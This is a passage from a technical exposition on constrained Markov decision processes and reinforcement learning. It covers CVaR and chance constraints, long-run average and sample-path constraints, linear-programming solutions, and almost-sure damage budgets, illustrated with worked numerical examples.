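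A chance constraint counts breaches but ignores their size. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) takes size into account. It is the mean cost of the worst 1 − α share of runs, so with α = 0.95 and 1,000 equally likely runs, it is the mean of the 50 most expensive. A standard formula for it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\nu}\left(\nu+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big]\right).$$

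The best ν is the lowest cost in the worst share. The second term adds the average amount by which runs in that share exceed this cost. With α = 0, CVaR is the mean cost, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the highest cost a run can have. The constraint is $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le B$.

Readers need to check what α means in each paper. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses α for the worst share in one formula and for the remaining share in another.

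The table compares five policies with a budget of 25, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.95.

| Total cost of a run | Mean | Probability above 25 | Mean of worst 5% | Constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (90% of runs) or 25 (10%) | 11.5 | 0% | 25 | All four |
| 10 (95%), 20 (4%) or 40 (1%) | 10.7 | 1% | 24 | CVaR, chance, expected |
| 10 (96%) or 200 (4%) | 17.6 | 4% | 162 | Chance, expected |
| 10 (96%) or 1,000 (4%) | 49.6 | 4% | 802 | Chance |
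| 0 (50%) or 40 (50%) | 20 | 50% | 40 | Expected |

The almost-sure budget is the strictest constraint. If no run costs more than *B*, the mean cost of the worst runs is also at most *B*, so the CVaR constraint holds.

The CVaR constraint in turn implies the expected budget constraint, because the mean cost of all runs is never higher than the mean cost of the worst ones. It also implies a chance constraint with δ = 1 − α. If more than 5% of runs cost over 25, the worst 5% would all cost over 25, and their mean cost would be over 25 too. The last two rows of the table show that neither the chance constraint nor the expected budget constraint implies the other.

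A chance constraint suits limits where any breach is equally bad, such as a deadline after which a delivery is worthless. CVaR is better when a large excess does more harm than a small one. *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plans trajectories with chance constraints on control effort and final distance from the target. The method simulates many runs, sorts them from furthest within the limit to furthest beyond it, and requires the run at the chosen percentile to comply. With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, this is the 950th run.

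Both constraints are harder to handle than an expected budget. Lu and Yi (2026) explain in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that an expected cost is a linear function of the occupancy measure, but that the probability of a breach depends on how costs add up within each run. For example, a cost of 10 in every run has the same mean as a cost of 100 in one run out of ten. With a budget of 25, the probability of a breach is zero in the first case and 10% in the second.

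CVaR has a similar difficulty. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that optimising the CVaR of a whole run does not break down into optimising the CVaR of each step. It also says that the usual policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy by small adjustments based on sampled runs, use samples inefficiently. With α = 0.95, CVaR's average leaves out 950 of every 1,000 runs.

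Some work applies CVaR to single steps instead of whole runs. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) constrains the CVaR of a quantity such as velocity, measured over states and actions. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, minimise the CVaR of the cost of a single period once the system has settled into steady operation. They point out that this measure does not distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters. A power line overloaded for one hour in every 20 has the same long-run CVaR as one overloaded equally badly for 20 consecutive hours in every 400. If the line can withstand one hour but not 20, the designer has to limit the total overload over a stretch of time.

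### Long-run averages that most runs must meet

A long-run average can also have a limit that applies to a set share of runs. Chatterjee and colleagues maximise an expected average subject to such a limit. With a reward *r* and a cost *c*, their problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}_\pi\!\left(\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(s_t,a_t)\le b\right)\ge p .$$

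With *p* = 1 this is the sample-path average constraint, and with *p* = 0 there is no constraint. In the factory that cannot reopen, the best reward is 1 − *p*.

One of their examples is an investor who wants the highest expected long-run profit, with at least a 95% probability of not making a loss. Suppose the investor has to commit to one of two ventures. The safe one earns 1 a year. The risky one settles at a profit of 10 a year with probability 0.9 and at a loss of 5 a year with probability 0.1, so its expected profit is 8.5 a year. If no run may make a loss, the investor has to take the safe venture and earns 1 a year. If a 5% probability of loss is allowed, the investor can toss a fair coin to choose between the two, which gives exactly that probability of loss and an expected profit of 4.75 a year.

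Haviv's objection to expected constraints applies here too. Once the coin has selected the risky venture, the probability of a loss is 10%, twice the limit. This matters less to a fund that holds many such ventures than to a single investor.

If there are several limits, the designer must decide whether the required share of runs applies to each limit separately or to all of them together. When 80% of runs must meet a limit on speed and 80% must meet a limit on price, as few as 60% may meet both. Chatterjee and colleagues allow either version. Their linear program divides the runs into groups according to which limits each group will meet. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the model, but exponentially with the number of limits if each limit has its own share.

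They also describe a premium download service that promises an average of 10 megabits per second, with at least 5 on 95% of connections and at least 8 on 80%. The operator can hire extra servers to keep these promises and wants to maximise revenue minus the cost of hiring them. The two percentage promises alone guarantee a mean of only 0.8 × 8 + 0.15 × 5 = 7.15 megabits per second. The promise of an average of 10 alone would let the operator give half of the connections 20 and the other half nothing. Customers who care about both the average speed and the speed on most connections therefore need both kinds of promise.

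### Meeting a chance constraint through the mean

For a cost that is never negative, Markov's inequality turns a limit on the mean into a limit on the probability of a breach:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(C>B)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]}{B}.$$

Runs that cost more than *B* contribute at least *B* times their probability to the mean, so a policy with a mean cost of at most δ*B* exceeds *B* with probability at most δ, which meets the chance constraint. A designer can find such a policy with any method for expected budgets.

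This convenience requires a much stricter limit on the mean cost. With a budget of 25 and δ = 0.01, the mean must be at most 0.25. A policy that costs exactly 20 in every run never exceeds the budget, yet its mean is 80 times that limit. Any looser limit on the mean alone would allow some policies to exceed the budget with probability above δ. For example, a limit of 0.3 would allow a policy that costs 26 in 1.15% of runs and nothing in the others.

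The condition is strict enough to guarantee the CVaR constraint with α = 0.99. The worst 1% of runs contribute at most the whole mean of 0.25, so their mean is at most 0.25 / 0.01 = 25.

Lu and Yi measured how much return is lost by replacing a chance constraint with a bound on the mean in a simulated power network with a battery. The chance constraint allowed the discounted total severity of line overloads to exceed 0.3 with a probability of at most 0.15, which Markov's inequality guarantees if the mean is at most 0.045. The best policy they found under this bound had a return of 4.455, about 0.2% below the 4.464 of the best deterministic policy under the chance constraint itself.

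The methods differed much more in how much data they needed. With 5,000 samples for each state-action pair, Lu and Yi's algorithm for the chance constraint found the best deterministic policy in all 60 trials. The method based on Markov's inequality returned no policy in tests with up to 10,000 samples per pair. The loss in return may also be larger in other models, especially with a smaller δ, since the allowed mean shrinks in proportion to δ.

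A designer who can estimate the variance of the cost as well as its mean may get a more generous condition. Tangri and Calliess use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability that a quantity exceeds its mean by a given amount. If the cost has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chance constraint holds whenever

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\delta}-1}\ \le\ B .$$

With a budget of 25 and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 9.95, so a policy whose cost has a standard deviation of 1 may have a mean cost of up to about 15 instead of 0.25. But if the standard deviation is 2.5 or more, the allowed mean is close to zero or the condition fails. Tangri and Calliess note that every policy that meets Cantelli's condition also meets the corresponding CVaR constraint.

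Wachi and colleagues describe another conversion, for a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. This probability is at most the expected number of steps in unsafe states, so keeping that number within the same limit is enough. The resulting constraint is stricter than necessary if runs that enter an unsafe state stay there for a long time. If one run in 100 enters an unsafe state and stays for 50 steps, the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, although the probability is only 0.01. Counting only the first entry makes the two equal, but the state then has to record whether the run has already entered an unsafe state.

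The same idea works for a budget. If each run that exceeds the budget incurs a cost of 1, the expected cost equals the probability of exceeding the budget, so the conversion is exact. Tangri and Calliess point out that this cost is very sparse. With δ = 0.01, a learner that meets the constraint incurs it in at most about one run in 100.

### For and against probability-one limits

A probability-one limit protects every run, and nobody has to accept a higher risk because of an earlier lottery. In a finite model, a policy meets an almost-sure budget if no possible run exceeds it, so the designer needs to know only which transitions can happen, not their exact probabilities. If an engineer estimates the probability of a fault at 0.1% and the true figure is 1%, a policy designed for a chance constraint may violate it, but a policy designed for an almost-sure budget still meets it.

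Repeated runs are another reason to prefer a constraint that holds with probability one. If each run independently has a 1% probability of a breach, the probability of at least one breach in 100 runs is 63%. To keep the probability of any breach in 1,000 runs at 1%, the per-run probability δ has to be about 0.00001. Estimating such a small probability accurately takes a great deal of data.

The main argument against almost-sure constraints is that they can rule out every useful policy, because they forbid a one-in-a-billion breach as strictly as a likely one. The theory of Sootla and colleagues allows models with Gaussian noise, in which disturbances of any size have positive probability. If a large enough disturbance can push a run over budget whatever the agent does, no policy satisfies the constraint. Even when some policy satisfies it, the reward is usually lower than under a constraint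 in expectation, as Wachi and colleagues observe.

The guarantee also depends on what the designer includes in the model. If the designer leaves out the extreme gust, a safe landing with probability one becomes possible in the model, but the real aircraft is no safer. A chance constraint at least requires the designer to state how much risk remains, although that figure also depends on the model.

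Probability-one limits work best for harms that the agent can always avoid, for example by stopping or refusing to start. For harms that can happen whatever the agent does, a designer can calculate the lowest probability of a breach that any policy achieves and set δ no lower. A system may need both kinds of limit. For example, a probability-one limit could forbid an autopilot from beginning an approach with too little fuel for a second attempt, while a chance constraint covers the touchdown. This follows Chong and colleagues' advice to constrain only what a decision can influence.

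## Computing a policy for a long-run average constraint

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can compute an optimal policy for a long-run average constraint, or one as close to optimal as desired. In a unichain model, one linear program is enough for both the expected and the sample-path constraint. If runs can settle in different parts of the model, the two constraints need different calculations and lead to different kinds of policy.

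### The linear program

The variables are the entries of an occupancy measure. Let $x(s,a)$ be the long-run fraction of time spent in state *s* taking action *a*, and let $P(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that this action leads to state *s′*. The program is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad &\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\ \text{subject to}\quad &\sum_a x(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\quad\text{for every state }s',\\ &\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)=1,\qquad x(s,a)\ge 0,\\ &\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le b.\end{aligned}$$

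The first condition, *balance*, is that in the long run the process enters each state as often as it leaves it. The next line requires the variables to be nonnegative and add up to 1, because they are fractions of time. The last line limits the average cost. If there are several costs, there is one such line for each.

In the courier van example, the limit is €40 a day and every worn van goes to the garage. The three variables are the fractions of days spent on short rounds, on long rounds and in the garage. Balance requires the garage fraction to be 0.2 times the long-round fraction. The limit restricts the garage fraction to at most 40/300 = 2/15, so long rounds can take up 2/3 of days, and short rounds fill the remaining 1/5.

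To turn a solution into a policy, divide each entry by the total for its state:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x(s,a')}.$$

For a sound van, this gives long rounds a probability of (2/3) / (2/3 + 1/5) = 10/13, the figure used earlier. The formula does not apply to a state whose total is zero. In a unichain model, any action can be chosen in such a state, because the run eventually leaves it for good.

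*Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) states the standard result that, in unichain models, the resulting policy is optimal even among history-dependent policies and its averages do not depend on the starting state.

The program is written in terms of fixed fractions of time, but it covers every history-dependent policy, including those whose fractions never settle. For example, if a driver makes short rounds for one day, long rounds for 10, short rounds for 100 and so on, the fraction of days on short rounds keeps swinging between about 9% and 91%. To account for such policies, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines the occupancy measure of a general policy as the set of all limits that the fractions approach along some sequence of times.

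Brázdil and colleagues use such a limit to show that no policy can do better than the program's optimum. Over *T* steps, the number of times a run enters a state and the number of times it leaves differ by at most one. Divided by *T*, this difference goes to zero as *T* grows, so every such limit satisfies balance. The limit's cost is at most the highest level to which the policy's average cost keeps returning, so the limit also meets the cost bound *b*. Its reward is at least the lowest level to which the policy's average reward keeps returning. The program therefore has a solution at least as good as the policy.

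The solution also needs little randomisation. Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, proved that a unichain model with *K* limits has an optimal stationary policy that randomises in at most *K* states. With one limit, that is at most one state, even if the model has a million. A linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region. At a corner, the number of positive variables is at most the number of states the run keeps visiting plus *K*. Each of those states needs at least one action, so at most *K* extra actions remain, and the policy randomises only in states that have an extra action.

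### The fast–slow machine and the price of cost

A machine has two modes. Each step in fast mode has reward 10 and cost 1, and each step in slow mode has reward 4 and cost 0.2. The operator can change mode freely, and the average cost must not exceed 0.5.

The model needs only one state, so balance holds automatically. If the machine runs fast for a fraction *f* of the time, the average cost is *f* + 0.2(1 − *f*) = 0.2 + 0.8*f*, which equals 0.5 when *f* = 0.375. The best average reward is therefore 0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × 4 = 6.25.

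Replacing the constraint with a penalty of λ per unit of cost leads to the same answer. Taking action *a* in state *s* then yields $r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)$, and the problem becomes an ordinary unconstrained one. For every λ ≥ 0, the best average value of this problem plus λ*b* is an upper bound on the average reward of any policy that meets the constraint, because such a policy incurs an average penalty of at most λ*b* per step.

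| Price λ | Value of a fast step | Value of a slow step | Better mode | Its average cost | Upper bound on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | Fast | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | Fast | 1 | 7.5 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Tie | 0.2 to 1 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | Slow | 0.2 | 7 |

The lowest bound is 6.25, at λ = 7.5, which is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit. This bound equals the best reward. The two are always equal in a finite linear program if some policy meets the limit. Yu (2019), in *On Linear Programming for Constrained and Unconstrained Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes*, proves that they are also equal for a class of models with infinitely many states.

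The multiplier also measures how much more the machine can earn per unit increase in the limit. If the limit rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the machine can run fast half the time and earn 7, which is 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.75 more. This rate applies to limits between 0.2 and 1. No policy can meet a limit below 0.2, and a limit above 1 has no effect, so the multiplier there is zero.

Knowing the correct multiplier λ is not enough to find the policy. A *greedy* policy takes whichever action has the higher value at the current λ. At λ = 7.4 it always runs fast, at twice the permitted cost, and at λ = 7.6 it always runs slow and gets a reward of only 4. At exactly 7.5 the two modes tie, so every mix of them is equally good in the unconstrained problem, including mixes that break the limit. The fraction 0.375 comes from the separate condition that an optimal policy must use up the whole allowance when the multiplier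 is positive.

*Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Kurano and Huang, 1994) uses this to construct a policy. The method finds the smallest Lagrange multiplier for which some optimal policy has an average cost no higher than the limit. If that policy's cost equals the limit, it solves the constrained problem. Otherwise, the method mixes it with another policy. In the machine example, the multiplier is 7.5, and the method mixes "always fast" with "always slow".

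In a model with several states, the tie appears only when we count each action's effect on future rewards and costs. For the van, the multiplier is 11/30 of a parcel per euro. At that rate, a €300 repair is equivalent to losing 110 parcels, and the day in the garage loses another 40. A worn van is therefore worth 150 parcels less than a sound one. The long round earns 30 more parcels than the short one but has a 20% chance of causing this loss, and 0.2 × 150 = 30, so the two rounds tie.

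### Replacing the coin with a schedule

The machine's operator can toss a biased coin before each step and run it fast with probability 0.375. The average cost of almost every run then tends to 0.5, but about half of the runs are still over the limit at step 1,000 because of random variation.

A fixed schedule removes this variation. Over eight steps, the machine can run

slow, slow, fast, slow, slow, fast, slow, fast,

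and then repeat. Each cycle has a total cost of 3 × 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 4 and a total reward of 3 × 10 + 5 × 4 = 50, so the averages are 0.5 and 6.25. Every run has the same averages, and with the fast steps in these positions, the average cost never exceeds 0.5 at any step. The schedule needs a counter from one to eight, so it is not a stationary policy.

Ross proved that a "round-robin" policy of this type is optimal in any unichain model with a single limit. In the van model, the counter would advance only on mornings when the van is sound, and the policy would select the long round on 10 of every 13 such mornings. The average cost still varies between runs, because the driver cannot control when the van wears out.

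Ross also conjectured that a "steering" policy, which uses the entire past, is optimal. For the machine, one such policy is to run fast whenever that keeps the average cost so far at or below 0.5, and slow otherwise. This policy produces the eight-step schedule above.

In a unichain model, both constraints have the same optimum, so the linear program also solves the sample-path problem. Kurano and Huang prove this for models that may have infinitely many states and actions, assuming continuity conditions hold and every stationary policy leads to a single recurrent class.

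### Expected constraints when runs can settle in different places

In a multichain model, the program above can go wrong in two ways. With a limit of 0.5, both occur in the factory that can close but never reopen.

The program does not account for where the run starts, so solving it in effect means choosing a starting point along with a policy. For the factory, it gives a reward of 0.5 whether the factory begins open or closed, although a closed factory can never earn anything. According to Yu, Denardo was apparently the first to recognise this connection for finite models. To handle this in unconstrained multichain problems, Denardo solved such programs repeatedly on smaller and smaller sets of states.

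Even when the reward is right, the policy obtained by division may be wrong. If the factory starts open, the solution has it running half the time and closed half the time, with all the running time assigned to the action "stay". Division therefore gives a policy that stays with probability 1, at twice the permitted cost. Atia, Beckus and colleagues (2020) explain the general problem in *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs*. In a unichain model, each solution corresponds to one stationary policy, but in a multichain model, many solutions can lead to the same policy, whose actual occupancy measure may differ from the solution used to compute it.

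Brázdil and colleagues add variables for the *transient phase*, the part of a run before it settles. Their method starts by finding the *maximal end components* of the model. An end component is a set of states with a choice of permitted actions in each. Using only those actions, a run can stay in the set forever and get from any state in it to any other. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it. Under any policy, almost every run eventually stays in one maximal end component.

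The extra variables are $y(s,a)$, the expected number of times that the policy takes action *a* in state *s* before settling, and $z(s)$, the probability that it settles on a visit to *s*. For a run starting in $s_0$, they must satisfy

$$\mathbf 1[s=s_0]+\sum_{s',a}y(s',a)\,P(s\mid s',a)=\sum_a y(s,a)+z(s)\quad\text{for every state }s,$$

where the first term is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others. The left side is the expected number of visits to *s* before settling. Each visit ends either with another action of the transient phase or with the decision to settle. The probabilities $z(s)$ must add up to 1 over the states in maximal end components.

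One more condition links the two phases. For each maximal end component *C*,

$$\sum_{s\in C}z(s)=\sum_{(s,a)\in C}x(s,a).$$

If 30% of runs settle in a set, that set therefore accounts for 30% of long-run time in the occupancy measure. The variables $x(s,a)$ must still satisfy the balance equations and the cost limit.

For the factory, the solution is the coin policy, which settles in the running state with probability 0.5 and otherwise closes the factory. Its one bit of memory records whether the run has settled.

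*Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* (1984) gives an algorithm for the general multichain case, where an optimal policy may have to be randomised and nonstationary. According to Atia and colleagues, Kallenberg's method from the same period required heavy computation and could produce a different decision rule at every step. Krass and Vrieze later proposed starting with one policy and deciding at random at each step whether to switch permanently to another.

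Brázdil and colleagues showed how to compute a policy with two memory states in polynomial time. An earlier paper, whose claim about stationary policies they refuted, had given only an NP algorithm, which does not guarantee polynomial running time. Checking whether a given combination of averages is achievable also takes polynomial time.

Some applications still need a stationary policy, for example because the controller has no memory. Atia and colleagues find one by restricting the search. In one version, they consider only policies that settle in the parts of the model that no action can leave, and that take every available action there with positive probability. This prevents those parts from splitting into smaller recurrent classes, so solutions and policies again correspond one to one. The restriction can greatly reduce the best achievable reward. In the factory, it falls from 0.5 to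 0 because only the closed state qualifies. They also develop a broader class of policies that can avoid low-reward actions, which substantially raises the reward in some of their tests.

In a communicating model, a policy can reach any state from any other, so the best reward is the same from every starting state and can be found without the extra variables. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) relies on this for a problem with limits on several average frequencies. Each corner of the set of occupancy measures comes from a deterministic stationary policy running inside one of its recurrent classes. An optimal solution is a mixture of these corners, and two are enough when there is only one limit.

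### The sample-path constraint: solve each part, then choose

Under the sample-path constraint, a run with low costs cannot make up for one with high costs. The designer can therefore apply the full limit *b* to each part of the model separately. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* introduced this approach, which divides the states into maximal recurrent classes and a set of transient states. In terms of maximal end components, the calculation has four steps.

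1. **Find the sets in which a run can remain.** Group the states so that, within each group, every state can be reached from every other. Remove every action that has a positive probability of leaving its group, and every state that has no actions left. Regroup what remains and repeat until nothing changes. This step depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities.
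2. **Solve the constrained program inside each set.** Use the linear program from the start of this section, restricted to the states and actions of the set. Each set is a communicating model in its own right, so the result is also the best reward that almost every run can earn there within the limit, at least to any desired accuracy.
3. **Discard the sets that cannot meet the limit.** These are the sets for which the program has no solution, because even the cheapest way of staying there costs more than *b*.
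4. **Choose where to settle.** Find the states from which some policy reaches a retained set with probability one, and allow only actions that keep the run among these states. Then treat the best reward of each retained set as a final payment for settling there, and maximise the expected payment over policies that settle with probability one. A run may pass through a discarded set if it is certain to leave.

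If step 4 rules out the starting state, no policy meets the constraint.

Suppose a firm must install one machine, chosen from three types, and can never replace it. The average cost must not exceed 0.5.

| Machine | Reward per step | Cost per step | Best reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable | 10 (fast) or 4 (slow) | 1 (fast) or 0.2 (slow) | 6.25 |
| Steady | 8 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Heavy | 12 | 0.6 | None |

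The firm can buy an adjustable machine directly. It can order from a dealer, who delivers a steady machine with probability 0.4 and an adjustable one with probability 0.6. Or it can bid at an auction for a sealed lot, which contains a steady machine with probability 0.7 and a heavy one with probability 0.3.

Each machine forms its own set, and step 3 discards the heavy one. Step 4 rules out the auction, because 30% of runs would end up with a machine that breaks the limit. Ordering from the dealer gives an expected reward of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 6.25 = 6.95, compared with 6.25 for buying directly. The firm should therefore order from the dealer and, if an adjustable machine arrives, run it fast 37.5% of the time.

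Under the expected constraint, the auction would be acceptable, with an expected cost of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46 and an expected reward of 9.2. Orders from the dealer would also earn more, because the steady machine's unused allowance would let the adjustable one run at an average cost of about 0.57.

In the factory that cannot reopen, the method discards the running state, because staying there costs 1 and the limit is 0.5. It keeps the closed state, which the factory can reach with probability one, so the best reward is 0.

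### Why a stationary policy is nearly enough

The final choice in step 4 is an unconstrained problem, so it has a deterministic optimal solution. Dynamic programming can solve it, which is consistent with Haviv's finding that sample-path constraints do not conflict with Bellman's principle. For each retained set, the only decision is whether to settle there or move on. The policy can therefore follow one rule in the sets where it settles and another everywhere else, regardless of how it reached the current state.

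Even within a single set, the solution of the program in step 2 may put weight on two recurrent classes that the corresponding stationary policy never connects. Brázdil and colleagues deal with this by giving every action in the set a small positive probability. They take the occupancy measure of a policy that chooses all actions uniformly at random, add a small multiple of it to the solution, and rescale. Under the new policy, the whole set is one recurrent class. If *M* is the largest reward or cost in absolute value and the added weight is at most ε/(2*M*), no average worsens by more than ε.

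This change may raise the average cost above the limit by up to ε. The designer can avoid this by first solving the program with a slightly lower limit, as long as some policy in the set meets it.

In *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, Ross and Varadarajan use parametric linear programming to construct nearly optimal stationary policies for communicating models. This method tracks how the solution of a linear program changes as a number in the program varies. Their techniques also give a simple proof that such policies exist for models without random transitions. The 1991 paper outlines an algorithm for finding such a policy in any finite model where some policy meets the constraint.

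When no policy complies with probability one, the same decomposition can be used to find the highest achievable share of compliant runs. Brázdil and colleagues show that this share equals the highest probability of reaching the retained sets. Calculating it takes polynomial time. If the auction were the firm's only option, the share would be 70%. A designer could then decide whether a 30% risk of breach is acceptable before setting a chance constraint.

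Earlier methods for this type of problem solved one linear program for each set and another to combine the results. Chatterjee and colleagues replace these with a single linear program. For limits that must hold with probability one, it can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the model and the number of averages.

### Several averages at once

When there is more than one average to control, such as a reward and a cost, stationary policies may get as close as desired to a target without meeting it exactly. In the factory where each reopening costs 1, stationary policies come close to an average reward of 0.5, but achieving exactly 0.5 requires longer and longer stays in each state, and therefore unlimited memory.

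No finite memory is enough there. A finite-memory policy that keeps reopening the factory uses a fixed positive share of the allowance on reopening, and one that eventually stays in one state either breaks the limit or earns nothing. Brázdil and colleagues use a similar two-state model to prove that the probability of meeting two requirements exactly can be zero under every finite-memory policy.

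The general construction, which also covers stochastic models, uses longer and longer stages instead of stays. The policy first follows a stationary policy within some small ε of the target, then a closer one in each new stage. Each stage must be much longer than all earlier stages together, so that their errors have little effect on the running average. It must also be long enough that the first steps of the next stage, before the next policy's averages have settled, have little effect either.

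This exactness has little practical value, since a stationary policy within 0.1% of the target is much easier to run and check. Brázdil and colleagues show how to compute such an approximation in time polynomial in the size of the model and 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. Approximating the whole trade-off curve takes time polynomial in the same two quantities but exponential in the number of averages. A designer with many limits can therefore check one proposed set of values quickly, but may not be able to survey all the alternatives.

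## Computing a policy that no run may take over budget

Castellano and colleagues illustrate the almost-sure budget with an agent that has two actions. Going left earns 1, does one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same state. Going right ends the episode and earns nothing. If no episode may do more than 5 units of damage, the best policy is to go left five times and then right, for a total reward of 5.

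No stationary policy can do this. The agent is in the same state before its first move as after its fifth, so a stationary policy goes left with the same probability *p* each time. It goes left six times in a row with probability *p*⁶, which is positive unless *p* is 0, so the only stationary policy that complies goes right on its first move and earns nothing.

### The same budget as an expected limit

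If the limit of 5 applies to the mean damage, a stationary policy can earn as much on average as going left five times. A policy that goes left with probability *p* makes an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) left moves, which equals 5 when *p* = 5/6. But the damage varies widely between episodes. It exceeds 5 units whenever the first six moves are all to the left, which has probability (5/6)⁶, or about 33%. About 2.6% of episodes do at least 20 units of damage, and one in six ends immediately with no reward.

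Suppose the designer keeps to stationary policies but wants no more than one episode in 1,000 to exceed 5 units of damage. Then *p*⁶ must be at most 0.001, so *p* can be at most 0.316. The mean damage falls to about 0.46, and the reward falls to less than a tenth of what the five lefts earn. A designer who relied on Markov's inequality alone would have to cut the mean damage further, to 0.005.

| Policy | Mean damage and mean reward | Episodes with no reward | Episodes over 5 units |
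|---|---|---|---|
| Left five times, then right | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Left with probability 5/6 | 5 | 17% | 33% |
| Left with probability 0.316 | 0.46 | 68% | 0.1% |

Castellano and colleagues plot the damage from the two kinds of policy side by side to show how differently the constraints behave. However, the five-lefts policy also has a mean damage of 5 and earns the same reward, so both policies are optimal under the expected constraint. The spread in damage comes from the restriction to stationary policies, which the standard methods for expected budgets produce. The expected constraint allows this spread but does not require it.

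### Adding the remaining budget to the state

The agent needs to know how much more damage is allowed. Let $K_t$ be the budget left at step *t*, so that $K_0=B$ and each unit of damage lowers it by one. If the agent sees the pair $(s_t,K_t)$ instead of $s_t$ alone, the single state of the example becomes six, one for each budget from 0 to 5. The best policy is now to go left if any budget remains and right otherwise. This policy is stationary and deterministic in the larger model.

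In this example, a step counter would work just as well, because every left does damage. Castellano and colleagues also consider a version in which a left does damage only with probability 0.6. An agent with only a step counter still has to stop after five lefts because all five may do damage, so it earns 5. An agent that tracks its remaining budget keeps going left until five units of damage have occurred. It never earns less than 5, and its mean reward is 5/0.6, or about 8.3.

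The best stationary policy under an expected limit of 5 has the same mean reward as the agent that tracks its budget, 8.3. However, the standard deviation of its reward is 8.8, compared with 2.4 for that agent, and about 11% of its episodes earn nothing.

Castellano and colleagues prove in two steps that state augmentation works in every finite model with unit damage. They first show that each policy for the original model corresponds to a policy for the augmented model with the same expected reward, and vice versa. This holds because the full history determines the remaining budget, and a history of remaining budgets shows when damage occurred.

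Second, they count a failure at every step that leaves the budget below zero. This count is never negative, so it is zero with probability one exactly when its expected value is zero. The almost-sure constraint on the original model is therefore equivalent to an expected constraint on the augmented model, with a budget of zero failures. Altman had already shown that stationary policies are enough for that type of problem.

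The price is a larger model. With 1,000 states and a budget of 5, there are 6,000 pairs of state and remaining budget.

### The smallest budget that makes an action safe

The augmented model still needs a test for which actions are safe, because an action may do no damage now but lead to a state where damage is unavoidable. Castellano and colleagues define the *minimal budget* $k_*(s,a)$ as the smallest budget with which the agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and be certain of never exceeding it, provided it chooses well afterwards.

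To derive a formula, follow what happens after the action. Chance picks one of the possible next states *s′*, perhaps with a unit of damage on the way. The agent then picks the next action, and its best choice is the one with the smallest minimal budget. The budget has to be enough for whichever next state occurs, so the worst one counts:

$$k_*(s,a)=\max_{s':\,P(s'\mid s,a)>0}\Big[d(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k_*(s',a')\Big].$$

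Here $d(s,a,s')$ is 1 if the transition can do damage and 0 if it cannot.

A policy complies if and only if it never takes an action whose minimal budget exceeds the remaining budget. After such an action, some possible sequence of events goes over budget whatever the agent does next. If the policy avoids these actions, every possible outcome leaves enough budget for at least one further action, so the agent never gets stuck. In the left–right example, the minimal budget is 0 for going right and 1 for going left, so the agent may go left whenever at least one unit remains.

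The formula defines $k_*$ in terms of itself, and many sets of numbers satisfy it because adding the same constant to every entry changes both sides equally. In the left–right example, 7 for going right and 8 for going left also satisfy the formula if the end state has the value 7. With a budget of 5, these numbers would wrongly rule out both actions.

Castellano and colleagues avoid this by starting with zero everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly. After *n* rounds, each entry is the budget the agent needs to get through the next *n* steps. The entries never fall, and they converge to the minimal budgets. If damage may recur forever, some entries rise without limit, but a designer can stop tracking an entry once it exceeds the budget.

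### A small chance counts in full

A warehouse robot can take a short route or a gravel track to its goal. The gravel always does one unit of damage. On the short route, the robot has a 1% chance of sliding into a ditch, which does one unit of damage, and climbing out has a 50% chance of doing another. The expected damage on the short route is 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015 units.

| Action | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
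|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb out of the ditch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Take the short route | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Take the gravel track | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first round calculates the damage that the next step can do. The second adds the cost of leaving the ditch, which raises the minimal budget for the short route to 2. The third changes nothing, so the calculation is complete.

With a budget of 2, the robot may take either route. With a budget of 1, it must take the gravel track and incur one unit of damage every time to avoid a one-in-200 chance of two units. The almost-sure constraint thus raises the mean damage from 0.015 to 1. This makes sense if the second unit would destroy the robot, but if each unit only adds to the repair bill, the designer should have limited the mean instead.

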